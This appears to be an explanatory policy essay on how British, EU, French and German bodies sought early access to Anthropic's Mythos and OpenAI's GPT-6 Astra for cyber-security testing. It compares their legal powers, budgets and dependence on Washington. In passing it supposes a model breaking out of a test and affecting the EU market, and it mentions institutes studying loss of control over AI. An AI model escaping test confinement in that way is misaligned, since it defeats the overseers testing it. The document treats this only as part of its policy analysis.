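By May the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to the model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told MEPs on 6 May that her staff had talked to Anthropic but did not have access. She said the company would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August, when the office's enforcement powers began. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that some of her officials thought the office was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

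Thirty MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to Mythos. Commission officials also planned to visit San Francisco. Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* reports that one person familiar with the plans thought any agreement would probably need the American government's approval.

Anthropic soon agreed in principle, and on 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join the company's early-access programme. But IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that the United States made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models that month, and had lifted the restriction by mid-July. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude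 Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

ENISA received a later version, Mythos 5, in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). OpenAI was much quicker. It offered the Commission access to a model with hacking skills in May, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Weakness in Brussels therefore cannot fully explain the long wait for Mythos, which had a lot to do with Anthropic and Washington.

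The legal basis for ENISA's access is unclear. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure produced the agreement or whether Anthropic would have shared the model anyway. No one has disclosed which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's copy, though these could change the results considerably. ENISA, which received the model, cannot fine Anthropic; that power belongs to the AI Office, a separate body.

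### France and Germany

In April, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in much the same position as the Commission. Its president, Claudia Plattner, told ZDFheute that her staff had not been able to test Mythos but had learned something about how it worked by talking to the developers. She thought tools this powerful raised questions of national and European security and sovereignty.

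In France, the government's advisory council on AI published a short note that month, Conseil de l’IA et du numérique's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), which described reactions to Mythos as ranging from panic to denial. Campus Cyber's *Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026), a longer paper on the consequences for France and Europe, followed in May. INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, tests frontier models for the state, which neither of these organisations does. No French official seems to have announced that INESIA had access to Mythos.

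In June, Germany's National Security Council approved the country's own AI security institute, DE-AISI. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the idea had gained wider attention during a public debate about criminals using Mythos against the financial system. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said the institute was modelled on the British one, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). It is supposed to assess AI risks and examine whether German law is ready for a crisis, as Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports.

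Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that Germany's AI safety institute began work in Berlin at the end of August. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency handles other aspects of safety. According to Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion agency, the institute's first subjects include cyber risks and, increasingly, loss of control over AI.

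Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wanted DE-AISI to have at least as much money as AISI and to concentrate on frontier models. It argued that other bodies already dealt competently with data protection, consumer protection and AI ethics. British ministers had reasoned in nearly the same way when they left bias out of AISI's work. Bitkom's position paper, *AI Security Institute* (2026), also asked for an exemption from the German rule that stops many publicly funded bodies from paying their staff more than civil servants earn. The drafters of the EU code of practice had envied AISI's high pay for technical experts, among other things.

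### Early access without power, and power without early access

| | Staff and money | Access to Mythos | Power over developers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | About £66 million a year, according to a newspaper column | Tested Mythos Preview in April, but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release in September | None |
| AI Office (EU) | 36 people when enforcement began | Talks but no model in spring; ENISA received Mythos 5 in September | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
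| INESIA (France) | Draws on existing public bodies | None reported | None |
| DE-AISI (Germany) | Draws on two existing agencies; permanent legal form undecided | None reported | None |

The entries on staff and money are the weakest. The £66 million figure for AISI comes from an opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, not from government accounts. The column also says AISI got £240 million in 2025, and the two figures are compatible if the larger sum has to last three to four years. The AI Office's 36 people are hard to compare with a budget, especially as the office also pays outside researchers to help it evaluate models.

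The legal difference is much clearer. A developer risks little by showing AISI an unreleased model, because AISI can neither fine it nor delay the release, and the developer may learn about a weakness before criminals do. But the developer can refuse. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

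The AI Office can demand documents and, if they are not good enough, evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq explains. The difficulty is timing, because the Act exempts research done before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that one Commission official thinks the Act could still apply if a model broke out of a test and affected the EU market. Developers send the AI Office a risk report before release, but that is no substitute for the model. It is doubtful that the AI Office could have demanded early access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small group of mostly American partners, even if the Office's powers had started in April.

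Suppose a new model can take over a typical hospital network. If AISI discovers this a month before release, it can warn the developer and the hospitals, but the developer may release the model anyway. The AI Office can restrict the model's sale in the EU, but if it discovers the danger a month after release, criminals have already had a month to use the model. If the developer allowed downloads, restricting sales would not remove the copies people already have.

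Some continental officials want to close this gap by making early access compulsory. In October Plattner called for regulation that goes beyond companies' voluntary commitments, and for a body to enforce it (Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*). The Hungarian government proposed requiring frontier laboratories to host independent evaluators, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Such a requirement would give the continent a right to the kind of early access AISI has had without one.

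### When Britain lost its access

Until September, British ministers could present voluntary access as a success. On 16 June, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given similar American bodies the chance. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

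Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a Commons committee chair in a letter that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Even so, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, so neither London nor Brussels had access to the newest version.

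Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and justified this by saying "they're American companies" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

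The Trump administration soon changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express quotes him as admitting to reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

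AISI therefore has better access than the AI Office but cannot count on keeping it. An EU law does not solve that problem, since the American restriction in June also delayed ENISA's access.

### Kendall's plan for the middle powers

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had already announced on 28 April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Other countries had taken an interest in AISI since its Mythos evaluation, and she promised that Britain would publish its best practice on testing in July. She insisted that none of this would weaken the relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

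Since December 2025 AISI has coordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the EU, Canada, Kenya and Singapore (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). France is also a member, but Germany had only an indirect role through the AI Office before it had its own institute. British and continental testers could compare methods through the network, but that doesn't help much if only one of them has access to the model.

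Kendall chose France and Germany as partners for work on AI-enabled hacking. A minister who believed the usual account, that they care only about rights, would hardly have done so. Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, later wanted a joint institute, so the interest was mutual.

### Different fears, or different allies and budgets

The Commission was concerned about Mythos even though it lacked access. Its officials asked for access for five months, and Sioli told MEPs that other models would soon have the same capabilities and put pressure on Europe's defences. Some of her colleagues were calmer, including Despina Spanou, who wanted countries to get on with basic protections under existing cybersecurity law. But AISI ended its report on Mythos with similar advice, recommending regular security updates and proper access controls.

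Industry and alliances explain part of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so Washington could decide which allies saw their models, and Britain usually got better access than the EU. Anthropic may also have been more comfortable with AISI because it has no power to punish the company. But the prospect of fines did not stop OpenAI from offering its model to the Commission less than three months before the AI Office gained the power to impose them.

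Three years of British funding support the moderate claim more than any of the summits does. Britain has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, justified AISI's work partly by the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves", not only from people misusing them. Germany is richer than Britain and could have paid for a similar institute at any time in those years, but it founded one only after Mythos. On this evidence, Britain gave catastrophic risk a higher priority, at least until 2026.

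But in those years the EU was writing a law that makes developers look for the same dangers, and comparisons of testing budgets leave out the political effort this took. Germany's decision to copy AISI within about two months of the Mythos announcement also suggests that the two countries had disagreed mainly about how urgent the danger was. If Germany now funds DE-AISI as generously as Bitkom wants, it will look as though Britain led in testing because it started earlier. If the institute remains a small group borrowed from two agencies, it will be fair to conclude that Germany still cares less about this kind of risk than Britain does.
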